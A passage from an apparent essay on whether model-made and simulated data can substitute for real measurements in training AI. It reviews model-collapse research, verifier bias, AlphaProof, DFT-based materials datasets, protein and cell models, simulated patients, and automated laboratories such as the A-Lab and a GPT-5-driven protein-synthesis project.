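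Shumailov and colleagues tested this by repeatedly training OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on its own continuations of Wikipedia articles. The model's perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the model got only slightly worse.

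That last result pointed to the main reply. Developers do not normally throw away their real data when they add synthetic data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two cases by training a series of small language models on simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new dataset as large as the original. If the new stories replaced the old ones, the next model was worse. If the researchers added them to the old ones, the next model was as good or slightly better. (The "original" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

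They also proved a version of this for a simple statistical model, a straight-line fit to noisy data. If the error from a single generation is 1 unit, the total error grows like this:

| What each generation trains on | Formula after *n* generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest synthetic data | *n* | 100 |
| Only synthetic data, but more each time | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* | 5.2 |
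| All data so far, including the original | at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*² | 1.6 |

The last sum never exceeds 1.65, no matter how many generations there are. But image models still got slowly worse when the researchers kept all the data, and their generated faces lost details such as glasses. More importantly, the proof shows only that the error stays small, not that the model gets better.

Researchers still disagree about how serious collapse is. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it and that a collapsed model almost never recovers. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is much higher than it would be with the same amount of natural data, so a model can improve and still count as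 collapsed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead use the word for errors that keep growing. A developer who has run out of natural data cares more about whether synthetic data is better than no extra data. The large corpora of 2026 combine synthetic text with trillions of tokens from the web, so they resemble the last row of the table much more than the first.

### Checkers with a bias

Retraining a model on its own output can improve the model, not just avoid damaging it, if a checker filters the output first. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved this for a simple statistical model in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, then tested it on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real images. The checker, a separate network trained on up to 60,000 real images, selected the most realistic tenth of the generator's output for retraining. After 40 rounds,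 the generator's best score was 21.2 (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. Without the checker, the images got much worse.

This passes Listgarten's test, because the new information came from 60,000 images that the checker was trained on and the generator was not. Checkers trained on fewer real images helped less, and some eventually made the generator worse.

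Yi and colleagues also proved that, in their setting, the model's estimates eventually settle on whatever the checker treats as correct, even if they began closer to the truth. Suppose a model correctly estimates a boiling point at 100 degrees, but the checker was built by someone who believes it is 102. The checker accepts more of the guesses near 102, the model trains on those, and its next estimate is slightly higher. After enough rounds, its estimate reaches 102. A strict checker only gets it there faster. If the checker is only slightly biased, the first few rounds can still help because they remove random errors, but the bias later outweighs that benefit. A developer who saw early improvement could therefore easily conclude that the loop was safe to continue.

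Checkers can also be too narrow. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes how organisations with little data can cause collapse by keeping only synthetic data that resembles their own. A hospital that did this would discard data on diseases it had never treated. But *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified selection of synthetic data worked much better than unverified data, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset.

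### AlphaProof

The cleanest working loop that anyone has described in detail is AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Silver and Sutton use as an example. They count its training data in whole proofs. The full account, by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, counts steps and problems instead. It describes the following process:

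1. The network learned to predict code and mathematical text. It then trained on about 300,000 single steps from human proofs in Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean. These steps contained only about 5 million tokens.
2. A second model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It made many versions of each, which gave about 80 million formal problems.
3. AlphaProof attempted these problems, with a random choice between trying to prove a statement and trying to disprove it. The network suggested steps, Lean carried them out or rejected them, and a search program followed up the most promising ones.
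4. When an attempt succeeded, its steps went into the training data. The system discarded failed attempts. In each batch of training data, 90% of the steps came from AlphaProof and 10% from people.
5. The improved network tried again, mostly on new problems and on those it solved only some of the time.

The main training took the equivalent of one of Google's AI chips running for about 80,000 days, spread over thousands of chips. Translating the problems took more computing, about 100,000 chip-days.

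AlphaProof got much better at problems outside its training data. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, and the combined result was enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof also needed less searching as it learned. The final version could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with a short search, while earlier versions solved fewer even with a far longer search. We would expect this if training had stored the results of past computation in the network, as with the Stockfish games.

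AlphaProof had several advantages that most research lacks. Rare successes were enough, as with OpenAI's October problems, because Lean filtered out the failures. Lean also checked every step as well as the finished proof. The human proofs gave the network some successes to start from.

Shortly before the Olympiad, the translating model correctly translated only 60% of a sample of Olympiad problems. Bad translations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still learn from proving or disproving the mistranslated problems. That supports the earlier guess that such mistakes matter less in training than in mathematics.

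However, a perfect checker was not enough by itself. With the largest computing budget, AlphaProof solved about 76% of past Olympiad problems in number theory but only 20% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, even though Lean is equally strict in both. One possible reason is that the translating model was also worst at combinatorics, so AlphaProof may have had fewer good problems to train on.

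Hubert and colleagues expected research mathematics to require a considerable further advance, because it often calls for new concepts as well as solutions. AI systems made much of that advance within a year, as the proofs of autumn 2026 show. AlphaProof still relied on people for its million original problems, so its results don't show whether models can set themselves useful problems.

### Fields without a proof checker

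*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that improve themselves or their output. It ranks the ways of checking that output, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and finds that demonstrated gains roughly follow this order. Training on self-made data works in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, and gets worse results elsewhere. Most of the papers are only months old, so the details may change, but the overall pattern is what we would expect from the calculations above.

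In one study, nine language models revised their own literary translations. The revisions were more fluent but not consistently more faithful to the original, and they moved towards the revising model's preferred style. This looks a lot like the boiling-point example, with the model's stylistic preference as the biased checker.

Checking is a little less reliable in programming than in mathematics, because a wrong program can pass every test somebody thought to write. In chemistry, a simulation can check results, but only as far as its physics is right. For a medical treatment or an economic policy, the only reliable check is the actual outcome. A model can predict the outcome and another model can grade the prediction, but both draw on the same past records.

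### What can be computed and what has to be measured

Whether model-made data can teach a successor anything new depends on the kind of knowledge. Theorems, algorithms and chess strategies follow from rules that people already know, so agents can work them out without new observations of the world, and a computer can often check them. The only firm limits are computing power and the supply of good questions. Where a computer can check the results, then, the need for new information doesn't prevent AI from making the data alone.

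Existing measurements also have consequences that nobody has noticed. One paper may report that a drug blocks a protein, and another that the same protein drives a different disease. A model that connects these findings has produced something useful. Gwern's daydreaming loop is designed to find such connections. The connection is only as reliable as the two papers. If one of them is wrong, more thought may reveal a contradiction with other results, but it can't replace the missing measurement.

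Facts that nobody has measured are harder for a model to produce. Some follow in principle from known laws. For example, quantum mechanics presumably determines the temperature at which a new compound starts to superconduct. Finzi and colleagues note that if a computer could simulate nature precisely enough, synthetic data could replace all natural data. But for most materials and all living things, the exact calculation is far beyond any computer. Other facts, such as which mutations a patient's tumour has or how many customers a shop will lose if it raises its prices, don't follow from laws alone.

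Suppose that each of 100 untested drugs independently has a 10% chance of working, and that this estimate already reflects everything anyone could infer from existing evidence. The arithmetic is the same as for the 100 attempts and the perfect checker, so we lack 47 bits of information about which drugs work. Agents could write a billion tokens about these drugs without supplying any of that information, whereas 100 good clinical trials would supply nearly all of it.

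## How far simulation can replace experiment

Running a clinical trial or making a new compound to test whether it superconducts is slow, but a simulation can sometimes predict the result in hours. Jack Hidary argues in *We're running low on data to train AI* that computed data can relieve the data shortage, because nobody could run a physical experiment for every possible drug combination or arrangement of atoms. Hidary runs SandboxAQ, which has an interest in such simulations, but even he expects laboratories to test the most promising candidates. How much laboratory work a developer could skip depends on where the simulation's predictions come from.

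### Known laws and fitted patterns

Some simulators compute results from known laws. A program that applies Newton's laws can calculate the path of a spacecraft that nobody has launched. Others are models that have learned patterns from past measurements. A model trained on house sales can price an ordinary house quite well, but it has little relevant data for pricing a castle.

When a simulator is fitted to measurements, its output, like other model-made data, contains no more information about the world than those measurements and the simulator's design did, though it can still help a successor. A law-based simulator also uses laws that hold for cases nobody has measured, so a successor can learn from its output about compounds that no laboratory has made. But the successor will also learn the simulator's mistakes, and running the simulator more won't reveal them.

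Many simulators mix the two approaches. Computing results directly from the laws is often too slow, so researchers run an approximate calculation many times and train a neural network to predict the results. The network is fast, but it adds its own errors to those of the approximate calculation.

### How density functional theory computes an energy

Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard law-based simulation in chemistry and materials science. A material's energy depends on how its electrons behave. Quantum mechanics has an equation for this, but it describes all the electrons jointly. If we divide the space around a molecule into 1,000 small boxes, describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers, one for each box. Describing two electrons takes a million, one for each pair of positions, and describing the ten electrons in a water molecule takes 10³⁰.

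DFT needs only the electron density, which is the amount of electron in each box. That takes 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. As Lee and Dieng (2025) explain in *Are Neural Scaling Laws Leading Quantum Chemistry Astray?*, two theorems from 1964 justify this shortcut. The density determines the total energy, and the true density is the one with the lowest energy. A DFT program therefore works roughly like this:

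1. It places the atomic nuclei and guesses the electron density.
2. It computes the energy of the electrons' motion, their attraction to the nuclei and their repulsion from one another.
3. It adds a correction for the subtler ways in which electrons avoid one another.
4. It adjusts the density and repeats the calculation until the energy stops falling.

Nobody knows the exact formula for the correction in step 3, so chemists use approximate ones. The correction is a small percentage of the total energy, but so are the energy differences that determine whether a material is stable, which means a slightly wrong correction can give the wrong answer. DFT also still takes a lot of computing. The amount grows with at least the cube of the number of electrons, so doubling the electrons takes at least eight times as much.

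### The gap between calculation and measurement

*Correcting DFT formation energies towards experimental accuracy using foundational MLIPs* (Reents, Bercx and Pizzi, 2026) compares computed and measured formation energies for crystals. A formation energy is the change in energy when a compound forms from its elements. Standard density functional theory (DFT) underestimated the stability of compounds by about 130 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom on average, partly because it overestimates how strongly the two atoms in an oxygen molecule bind.

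The two remedies tried were a neural network that imitates a version of density functional theory (DFT) that is more accurate but needs more computation, and a small model that had learned the typical difference between computed and measured values.

| Method | Average error (meV per atom) |
|---|---|
| Standard DFT | 178 |
| Network that imitates more accurate DFT | 85 |
| Standard DFT, corrected with measurements | 52 |
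| Network, corrected with measurements | 49 |

Correcting standard DFT with measurements helped more than switching to the better theory. After the correction, the starting version of DFT hardly mattered. Some measured data therefore seems able to replace a lot of additional simulation, at least for this property. The test compounds came from the same collection as those used to learn the correction, so the correction may work less well for very different compounds.

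An error of 50 meV is still large for some purposes. Reents and colleagues count a material as stable if its energy is within 25 meV per atom of the most stable alternative, though errors partly cancel when the materials are similar. But the measurements have an uncertainty of about 25 meV, and values in different databases can differ by more than 70 meV. When a simulation and a measurement disagree by amounts this small, it is hard to tell which is wrong. The next improvement may have to come from better measurements, as with the property whose published values Periodic's engineer found scattered.

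### What 140 million calculations bought

*The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of more than 140 million DFT calculations from a project led by Meta. The collection covers 83 elements and molecules of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took 6.6 billion core-hours, an average of about 47 per calculation.

More data helped. Networks trained on the full dataset performed 50% to 100% better than networks trained on a subset of 4 million calculations. For example, one medium-sized network's average energy error on molecules with unfamiliar formulas fell from 2.05 to 1.35 kilocalories per mole, still above the error of about 1 that chemists usually want. *MACE-POLAR-1* (2026) also found that networks trained on OMol25 did much better than three networks trained on smaller datasets, although two of those three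 had simpler designs built for speed.

This improvement of about a third took 35 times as much data. If the trend continued for the same network, the next improvement of a third would take another 35-fold increase:

140 million × 35 ≈ 5 billion calculations

6.6 billion × 35 ≈ 230 billion core-hours

Improving the network design often takes fewer resources than generating more data. Another network in the same comparison had an error of only 0.80 with the existing data. Levine and colleagues also think that fixing some errors, such as those for certain states of metal compounds, will take more than larger models.

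All these figures measure how closely a network matches DFT. The version of DFT behind OMol25 is one of the most accurate available for molecules, but a network that matched it exactly would also reproduce all its errors.

### Simple cases and real minerals

Networks trained on all this data can get very simple physics wrong. Two bare protons repel each other, and the energy of this repulsion is:

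*E* = 1/*R*

By Coulomb's law, the energy of two protons is 1/*R* in suitable units, where *R* is the distance between them, so halving the distance doubles the energy. Lee and Dieng found that the largest networks, including some trained on OMol25, could not reproduce this relationship. A program that computes results from the law gets this case right automatically, so the failure shows that the networks had learned something other than the law. However, a system with no electrons is unlike ordinary chemistry, and nobody needs a neural network to describe two protons.

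Lee and Dieng also trained smaller networks on up to several hundred thousand molecules, nearly all of them in their stable shapes. With more data, the networks got steadily better at predicting similar molecules, but no better at predicting what happens when the two atoms of a hydrogen molecule separate. Those predictions improved only after the researchers added stretched and compressed molecules to the training data.

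*UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that imitate DFT against measurements of about 1,500 real minerals. The minerals contain up to 23 elements, while structures in one common training set contain at most nine. Two of the six main networks failed on more than 85% of the minerals, because either the simulated crystal became unstable or the results were very inaccurate. Two others completed every simulation, but even the best networks had density errors above the 2% to 3% that Mannan and colleagues consider acceptable in practice.

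Two further networks, trained on much larger datasets, also completed every simulation, with density errors of 5.3% and 6.9%. One of them was trained on about 500 million structures, yet its predictions of one measure of stiffness were off by 79% on average. More simulated data mostly made the simulations more stable without making them accurate. These networks are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Testing only against DFT is still a problem, though, because low errors on standard computed tests didn't predict which simulations would fail.

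### Proteins: learning from predictions

The laws of physics also determine how a protein folds, but computing a whole protein's folding from quantum mechanics is infeasible. AlphaFold 2 is instead a fitted simulator, trained on decades of measured structures and some of its own predictions. AlphaFold 3 and many other models now also train partly on predicted structures.

*SimpleFold* (2025) compared versions of the same model trained on four datasets, ranging from 160,000 measured protein structures to a set that also included about 8.6 million predicted ones. Accuracy tended to rise with each addition. The final stage of training used only measured structures and a small set of high-quality predictions.

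The largest SimpleFold model was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2, which produced many of the predicted structures in SimpleFold's training data. On a hard test, SimpleFold averaged 0.72 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. SimpleFold has a much simpler design and doesn't look up related proteins, so the gap can't be due to the data alone. But we would expect this result if predicted structures mostly pass on what the earlier model had learned.

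*SeedFold* (2025) went further, training on 26.5 million structures, 147 times the number of measured ones. Its developers wanted so many because designs like AlphaFold 3's build in fewer assumptions about protein geometry and must learn the geometry from examples.

The quality of computer-generated training data matters as well as its quantity. *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding* (2025) found that AlphaFold's predicted structures differ systematically from measured ones. *Consistent Synthetic Sequences Unlock Structural Diversity* (2025) describes a model that designs new proteins. Training it on either of two carefully filtered sets, each with about 160,000 predicted structures, did not improve it. Training it on a set in which the sequences and structures matched each other better increased the diversity of its successful designs by 33%.

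### Proteins and drugs

Physics-based simulation can add something that predictions from an older model cannot. *Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025), a report from the drug-discovery company Genesis Molecular AI, describes a model, also called Pearl, that predicts how a drug-sized molecule fits into a protein. Few measured examples exist, so the company used physics-based methods to place many virtual molecules into known proteins. In one experiment, it made 582,065 synthetic structures from 910 proteins. A small version of Pearl placed the molecule correctly more often as the share of synthetic structures in its training data rose.

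The full model did much worse on unfamiliar cases:

| Test | Placed within 2 ångströms | Placed within 1 ångström |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 85% | 70% |
| 111 unpublished structures, chosen to differ from public data | 62% | 36% |

An ångström is a little less than the length of a typical chemical bond, and Dobles and colleagues show that an error of between 1 and 2 ångströms can mislead a chemist. The figures are also generous, since a case counts as a success if any of five attempts is right, and existing methods are poor at picking the best attempt. Some of Pearl's mistakes look like memorisation. It tends to put molecules into the pockets where training examples had them, even when the real molecule goes elsewhere. The synthetic data reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

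More recent work describes the same weakness. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) notes that accuracy depends strongly on how much a case resembles the training data. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that copying the answer from the most similar known cases is already a strong method for predicting how tightly molecules bind to proteins. A simulator that does little better than this helps little with a new kind of protein, where new data would be most valuable.

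### Virtual cells

A virtual cell is a model that predicts how a living cell will respond to a change, such as a drug or an altered gene. Nobody can compute this from physical laws, so developers train virtual cells on measurements, often of gene activity in millions of individual cells.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep learning models with deliberately simple rules. The data came from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the remaining pairs.

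One of the rules adds the two single effects. If boosting gene A raises the activity of gene C by 2 units, and boosting gene B raises it by 1, the rule predicts that boosting both will raise it by 3. All seven models had larger errors than this rule, even though it used no data on pairs.

Adding up the effects of two separate changes can't predict cases where the changes together do something different from that sum. Predicting these cases is the main reason to want a simulator, because anyone can do the sum without one. The researchers found about 5,000 such cases in the data, and no model predicted them better than a rule that assumes nothing in the cell changes.

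A simple model that was first trained on real gene-change experiments in another type of cell performed best on genes whose effects were missing from the training data. Training on large collections of undisturbed cells helped only a little. This is some of the best evidence for Periodic's and Lila's approach, since experimental data improved a model more than far more observational data did.

A Pfizer study, *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), also found that a simple method beat the best deep models. In *Systema*, simple averages did about as well as established models across ten datasets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result on a different task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a stimulus already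 tested on others. However, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, cites recent tests in which the large models do better on some measures, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

### Simulated patients

Delphi-2M predicts a person's future illnesses much as a language model predicts text. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained it on the health histories of 402,799 people in the UK Biobank, a large British research project. The model treats each diagnosis as a token and predicts the next one and when it will happen. By repeating this, it can generate a lifetime of invented diagnoses.

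Delphi-2M had an average AUC of about 0.76. This means that when it compares two people of the same sex and similar age, only one of whom is about to get a certain disease, it gives that person the higher risk about 76% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Predicting a whole life is much harder. In the first year of simulation after age 60, about 17% of the simulated diagnoses were right, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions from age and sex alone. After 20 years, the figure was below 14%.

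Shmatko and colleagues then trained a new copy of the model entirely on simulated patients. It scored 0.74 when tested on real people, so the simulated data had kept nearly everything useful in the real records. Such data could help a developer who can't access the records for privacy reasons. But the copy was slightly worse than the original, and nothing in the experiment suggests that training on more simulated patients would have helped it learn any medicine that the original hadn't.

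The simulated patients also pass on faults in the records. Hospital records were missing for some participants, and Delphi-2M's predictions came to depend on who had them. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, its predicted rates were on average ten times higher for people who already had another hospital record. Part of that difference is real, since sick people go to hospital, but part only reflects which records were available. A successor trained on the simulated patients could not separate the two.

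Delphi-2M scored 0.67 on 1.9 million Danes, slightly below its 0.69 on a similar British test, so it can make predictions for new people in a fairly similar country. That doesn't show it can predict the effects of new treatments, and Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating its patterns as causes. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, records will show that people on the drug die younger, and so will simulations based on those records, even if the drug saves lives. Finding out what the drug does requires giving it to some patients and withholding it from others who are otherwise similar.

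### Simulated markets and new policies

Hidary also suggests simulating markets, so that banks can prepare for kinds of crisis that have never happened. He gives no figures for how well simulated markets match real ones. Economics has few laws that a program could compute from, apart from bookkeeping rules such as the rule that every sale has a buyer. A market simulator therefore has to rely on past behaviour or on assumptions about how people behave.

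Past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy because people change what they do in response to it. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection to the forecasting models of the 1970s. For example, if a government announces that a subsidy for heat pumps will start in January, many buyers will wait, and autumn sales will fall. A model fitted to years without such an announcement would predict normal autumn sales.

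Language models could stand in for human subjects. A researcher can ask one to answer a survey as a 60-year-old farmer would, then as a young nurse, and repeat this for thousands of different people. On familiar questions the answers might well agree with real polls, but that would be weak evidence that the model can replace respondents, because it may have read those polls in pre-training. A better test would use a policy that nobody had tried when the model was trained, and compare the answers with what people actually did. Good agreement on old questions doesn't show how the model would do on this test, and economists need new data most for new policies.

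### When a simulation can stand in for a test

Simulators can go furthest beyond past data where the underlying rules are known. Density functional theory (DFT) is useful for a crystal that nobody has made because quantum mechanics applies to that crystal too. Simulators fitted to past data work well only when new cases resemble the old ones, as Danish patients resemble British ones.

Even a mediocre simulator can save a lot of laboratory work if someone checks its suggestions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate drugs work. Testing them at random takes about 100 tests for each success. A simulator that keeps 8 of the 10 good candidates and rejects 90% of the bad ones leaves 107 to test, or about 13 for each success. If the candidates are of an unfamiliar kind, and the simulator keeps only 5 of the good ones and rejects only 60% of the bad, it saves little, because each success still takes about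 80 tests.

Without such checks, searching harder leads to larger errors in the candidates selected, as it would with the critic in Gwern's daydreaming loop. Suppose 1,000 new crystals are all equally stable, and a simulator's errors average 50 meV per atom, as in the best results for formation energies. If the errors are random and independent, the top-ranked crystal will appear about 200 meV per atom more stable than it is. An agent rewarded by the simulator's score has the same problem. Measuring even the top 20 crystals would expose the error, and the developer could use the results to correct the simulator before the next search.

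## How fast physical, clinical and economic experiments can go

At its recent pace, the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, would take about three days to make and measure those 20 crystals. Finding out whether a drug prevents heart attacks takes years. The supply of new measurements depends on how much of the wait is due to people, which robots can shorten, and how much is due to the process being studied.

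### Inside an autonomous laboratory

In late 2025, AI agents at the A-Lab searched for salts that conduct lithium ions well enough to use in solid batteries. Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, describe how each round worked:

1. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 read the results so far and proposed new mixtures.
2. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, which took about 39 minutes per sample.
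3. A furnace heated up to six samples together. A heating cycle took 21 hours on average.
4. Robots ground up each product and prepared it for X-raying, which took another 37 minutes.
5. Instruments recorded an X-ray pattern, which shows what compounds have formed, and measured how well the product conducted.
6. Software interpreted the measurements and added them to the data for the next round.

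Some agents looked for general patterns and others tried to explain odd results. For example, one mixture of lithium, manganese, scandium and chlorine conducted poorly, and its X-ray pattern showed traces of an unreacted ingredient. An agent concluded that the reaction hadn't finished and raised the temperature from 450°C to 550°C in later attempts. A slightly adjusted version of the mixture then conducted three times as well.

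The laboratory made 352 samples in 53 days, about 6.6 a day. People designed 89 and the agents designed 263. Fei and colleagues report that the agents' success rate rose fourfold, from 1.33% of their first 75 samples (one success) to 5.33% of their last 75 (four successes). If the agents hadn't improved at all, chance would still split five successes at least this favourably about one time in five.

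Two furnaces holding six samples each could have heated about 727 samples in that time, so the laboratory used roughly half its capacity. One reason may be that samples can share a furnace only if they need the same heating programme. More furnaces would let the laboratory heat more samples per day, but each round would still take almost a day.

### Where people still step in

People sealed each X-ray sample under plastic film by hand and carried it to a machine outside the nitrogen-filled box where the robots work. Fei and colleagues say full automation was possible, but they chose against it because of cost, reliability and flexibility. People also deal with breakdowns. When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

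Setting up a laboratory takes more work than running it. *LAP* (2026), a proposal for a common language between agents and instruments, notes that the A-Lab's control software drives 28 devices of 16 types, each through a custom-written adapter. Most automated laboratories can therefore run only the procedures they were built for. This limit may be temporary. *Self-Building Labs* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes a system that starts from a scientific goal and designs the layout, the robots' skills and the workflow. The system has completed a real experiment, making tiny light-emitting crystals called quantum dots.

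Agents can also write some of the control code, but people don't yet fully trust it. In *CASCADE* (2025), researchers checked an agent's code before letting it start the A-Lab's devices. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that an agent at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory turns a scientist's goal into instructions for a robot but still needs an expert in the loop.

A laboratory's specialised equipment limits the variety of data it can produce more than the amount. A laboratory built to heat powders can measure thousands of them, but if the successor needs data on enzymes, someone has to build most of another laboratory. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, concludes that existing laboratories do useful work within a bounded set-up but do not amount to a general scientist that can work unattended.

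### The dispute over the A-Lab's new materials

In November 2023, the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. According to Chemistry World (2024), this took 17 days at 21 experiments a day. That is about 357 experiments, or about nine for each compound made.

Within months, Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They thought it had misidentified most of its products and that the rest were already known.

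Many of the errors involved how atoms are arranged. The computer predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, but in many real crystals two elements share the same positions at random, as when potassium replaces some of the sodium in table salt. The ordered and random versions can have nearly the same X-ray pattern. The A-Lab's software looked for the predicted ordered compound and counted a success when the pattern more or less fitted. Leeman and colleagues think about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials in which elements share positions at random.

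In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team say "new" had meant new to the prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes; the other four were inconclusive. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (2026) gives the revised total as 36 of 57 targets.

So the critics were right about novelty, but the two sides still disagree about how often the laboratory made what it was trying to make. The errors came mainly from the software that interpreted the robots' measurements, and people could reanalyse the patterns because the laboratory had kept them. A successor trained on the original conclusions would have learned dozens of false claims of discovery. Training on the raw measurements as well as the conclusions, or waiting for someone to check the conclusions,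 is therefore safer.

Explanations are even harder to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an experiment can confirm that something happened without confirming the agent's account of why. In the battery project, the agents often attributed a result to how the metal atoms were ordered, but the laboratory had no instrument that could detect this ordering. The project's research traces mix real measurements with untested explanations.

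The A-Lab's speed is also easy to overstate. Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* reported in 2023 that the $2 million laboratory could make and test up to 200 samples a day. Scientific American says it now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. If a person makes two samples a day, the laboratory would have to run at its full stated capacity to be 100 times as fast. At 21 samples a day it would be about ten times as fast, and at the battery project's pace only about three times.

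If the equipment lasts five years, it costs about $50 per sample at 21 samples a day and about $5 at 200 a day, not including staff and materials.

### Thirty-six thousand protein mixtures

Biology experiments can be much cheaper. In a project with the laboratory company Ginkgo Bioworks, OpenAI used GPT-5 to improve cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without growing living cells. The method mixes DNA with the contents of broken-up bacteria, salts, sugars and other ingredients. Small changes in the recipe can greatly affect how much protein the mixture makes.

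In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments. In each round, GPT-5 designed plates of 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. A program rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots then prepared the mixtures, left them for 20 hours and measured how brightly the fluorescent test protein glowed. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

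Over six months, the project tested 36,000 mixtures and collected almost 150,000 measurements. Smith and colleagues consider this enough data to support reinforcement learning. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698. Only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed in the six rounds had serious design errors.

People had a larger role than the word "autonomous" suggests:

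- They wrote the robots' programs, and they prepared and loaded the ingredients.
- After the first results turned out to be too noisy, they reformulated several ingredients.
- They bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested.
- Halfway through, they improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper that described the previous record.

The largest improvement came right after that last set of changes, so it is hard to tell how much GPT-5 contributed to it. The price also depends on a test that people did by hand. The $422 recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen, but only 0.29 grams per litre in the robots' plates.

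Another part of the saving came from using less DNA and extract, which made up over 90% of the old recipe's cost. Ginkgo's standard procedure set the amounts of both. At the paper's prices, using less of them accounts for roughly half the saving, assuming that this alone wouldn't have reduced the yield. It might well have, in which case GPT-5 deserves credit for maintaining the yield.

The result may not apply to every protein. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins, a standard test detected six and a more sensitive one detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the savings have yet to be demonstrated on other proteins.

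At the old record's price of $1,676 per litre, the ingredients for one tiny reaction cost about 3 cents, although plates, robots and staff cost more. Six rounds of 20 hours add up to five days, so nearly all of the six months went on things that better automation could, at least in principle, shorten, such as preparing plates, fixing problems and waiting for equipment. The last three rounds took only two months in total.

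### What outsiders can check at Lila and Periodic

Outsiders have less information about Lila and Periodic. Lila Sciences' *From prompt to CAR-T* (2026) reports that the company has made and tested over 950,000 sequences of mRNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. One of its designs produced as much of a blood-forming hormone on day 15 as a standard design did on day 2. Lila compared its designs with published ones because drug companies keep many of their best sequences secret.

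The company also used mRNA to make monkeys' immune cells attack their B cells, another kind of immune cell. Three scientists got from the idea to these results in under six months. Lila writes in the text of its announcement that the B cells stayed near zero through day 14, but in the description of its chart that they were back to 45% of their normal level by then. That is still much better than the 146% for the rival treatment. Lila doesn't say how many monkeys it used.

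Lila's cost claims are harder to assess. The company says the work cost about a tenth as much as conventional research, while Scientific American reports a company claim of roughly 1% of the cost of the leading effort. The two figures may use different baselines, and neither account shows how Lila calculated its figure.

For Periodic, the main evidence is Neon, the model that reads X-ray patterns. Outsiders can judge Neon's answers more easily than the laboratory's productivity. Periodic co-founder Ekin Dogus Cubuk also co-wrote the A-Lab paper, so the company presumably knows how badly automatic X-ray analysis can go wrong, and training a model for that analysis is a sensible response.

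### More experiments at once, and better ones

Some laboratories already run slow experiments in parallel on the scale that supporters of automated research have in mind. Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American. In each one, cells in a tiny well are treated and then photographed through a microscope.

Running experiments together can also reduce the number of rounds. Suppose a material forms only above a threshold temperature, which is equally likely to be any of 1,000 values. Each test shows only whether the threshold is above or below the temperature tested. Testing one temperature at a time takes ten rounds, because each test halves the range. Testing nine evenly spaced temperatures together takes three rounds, because each round divides the range by ten.

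| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Time at 21 hours a round | Time at three years a round |
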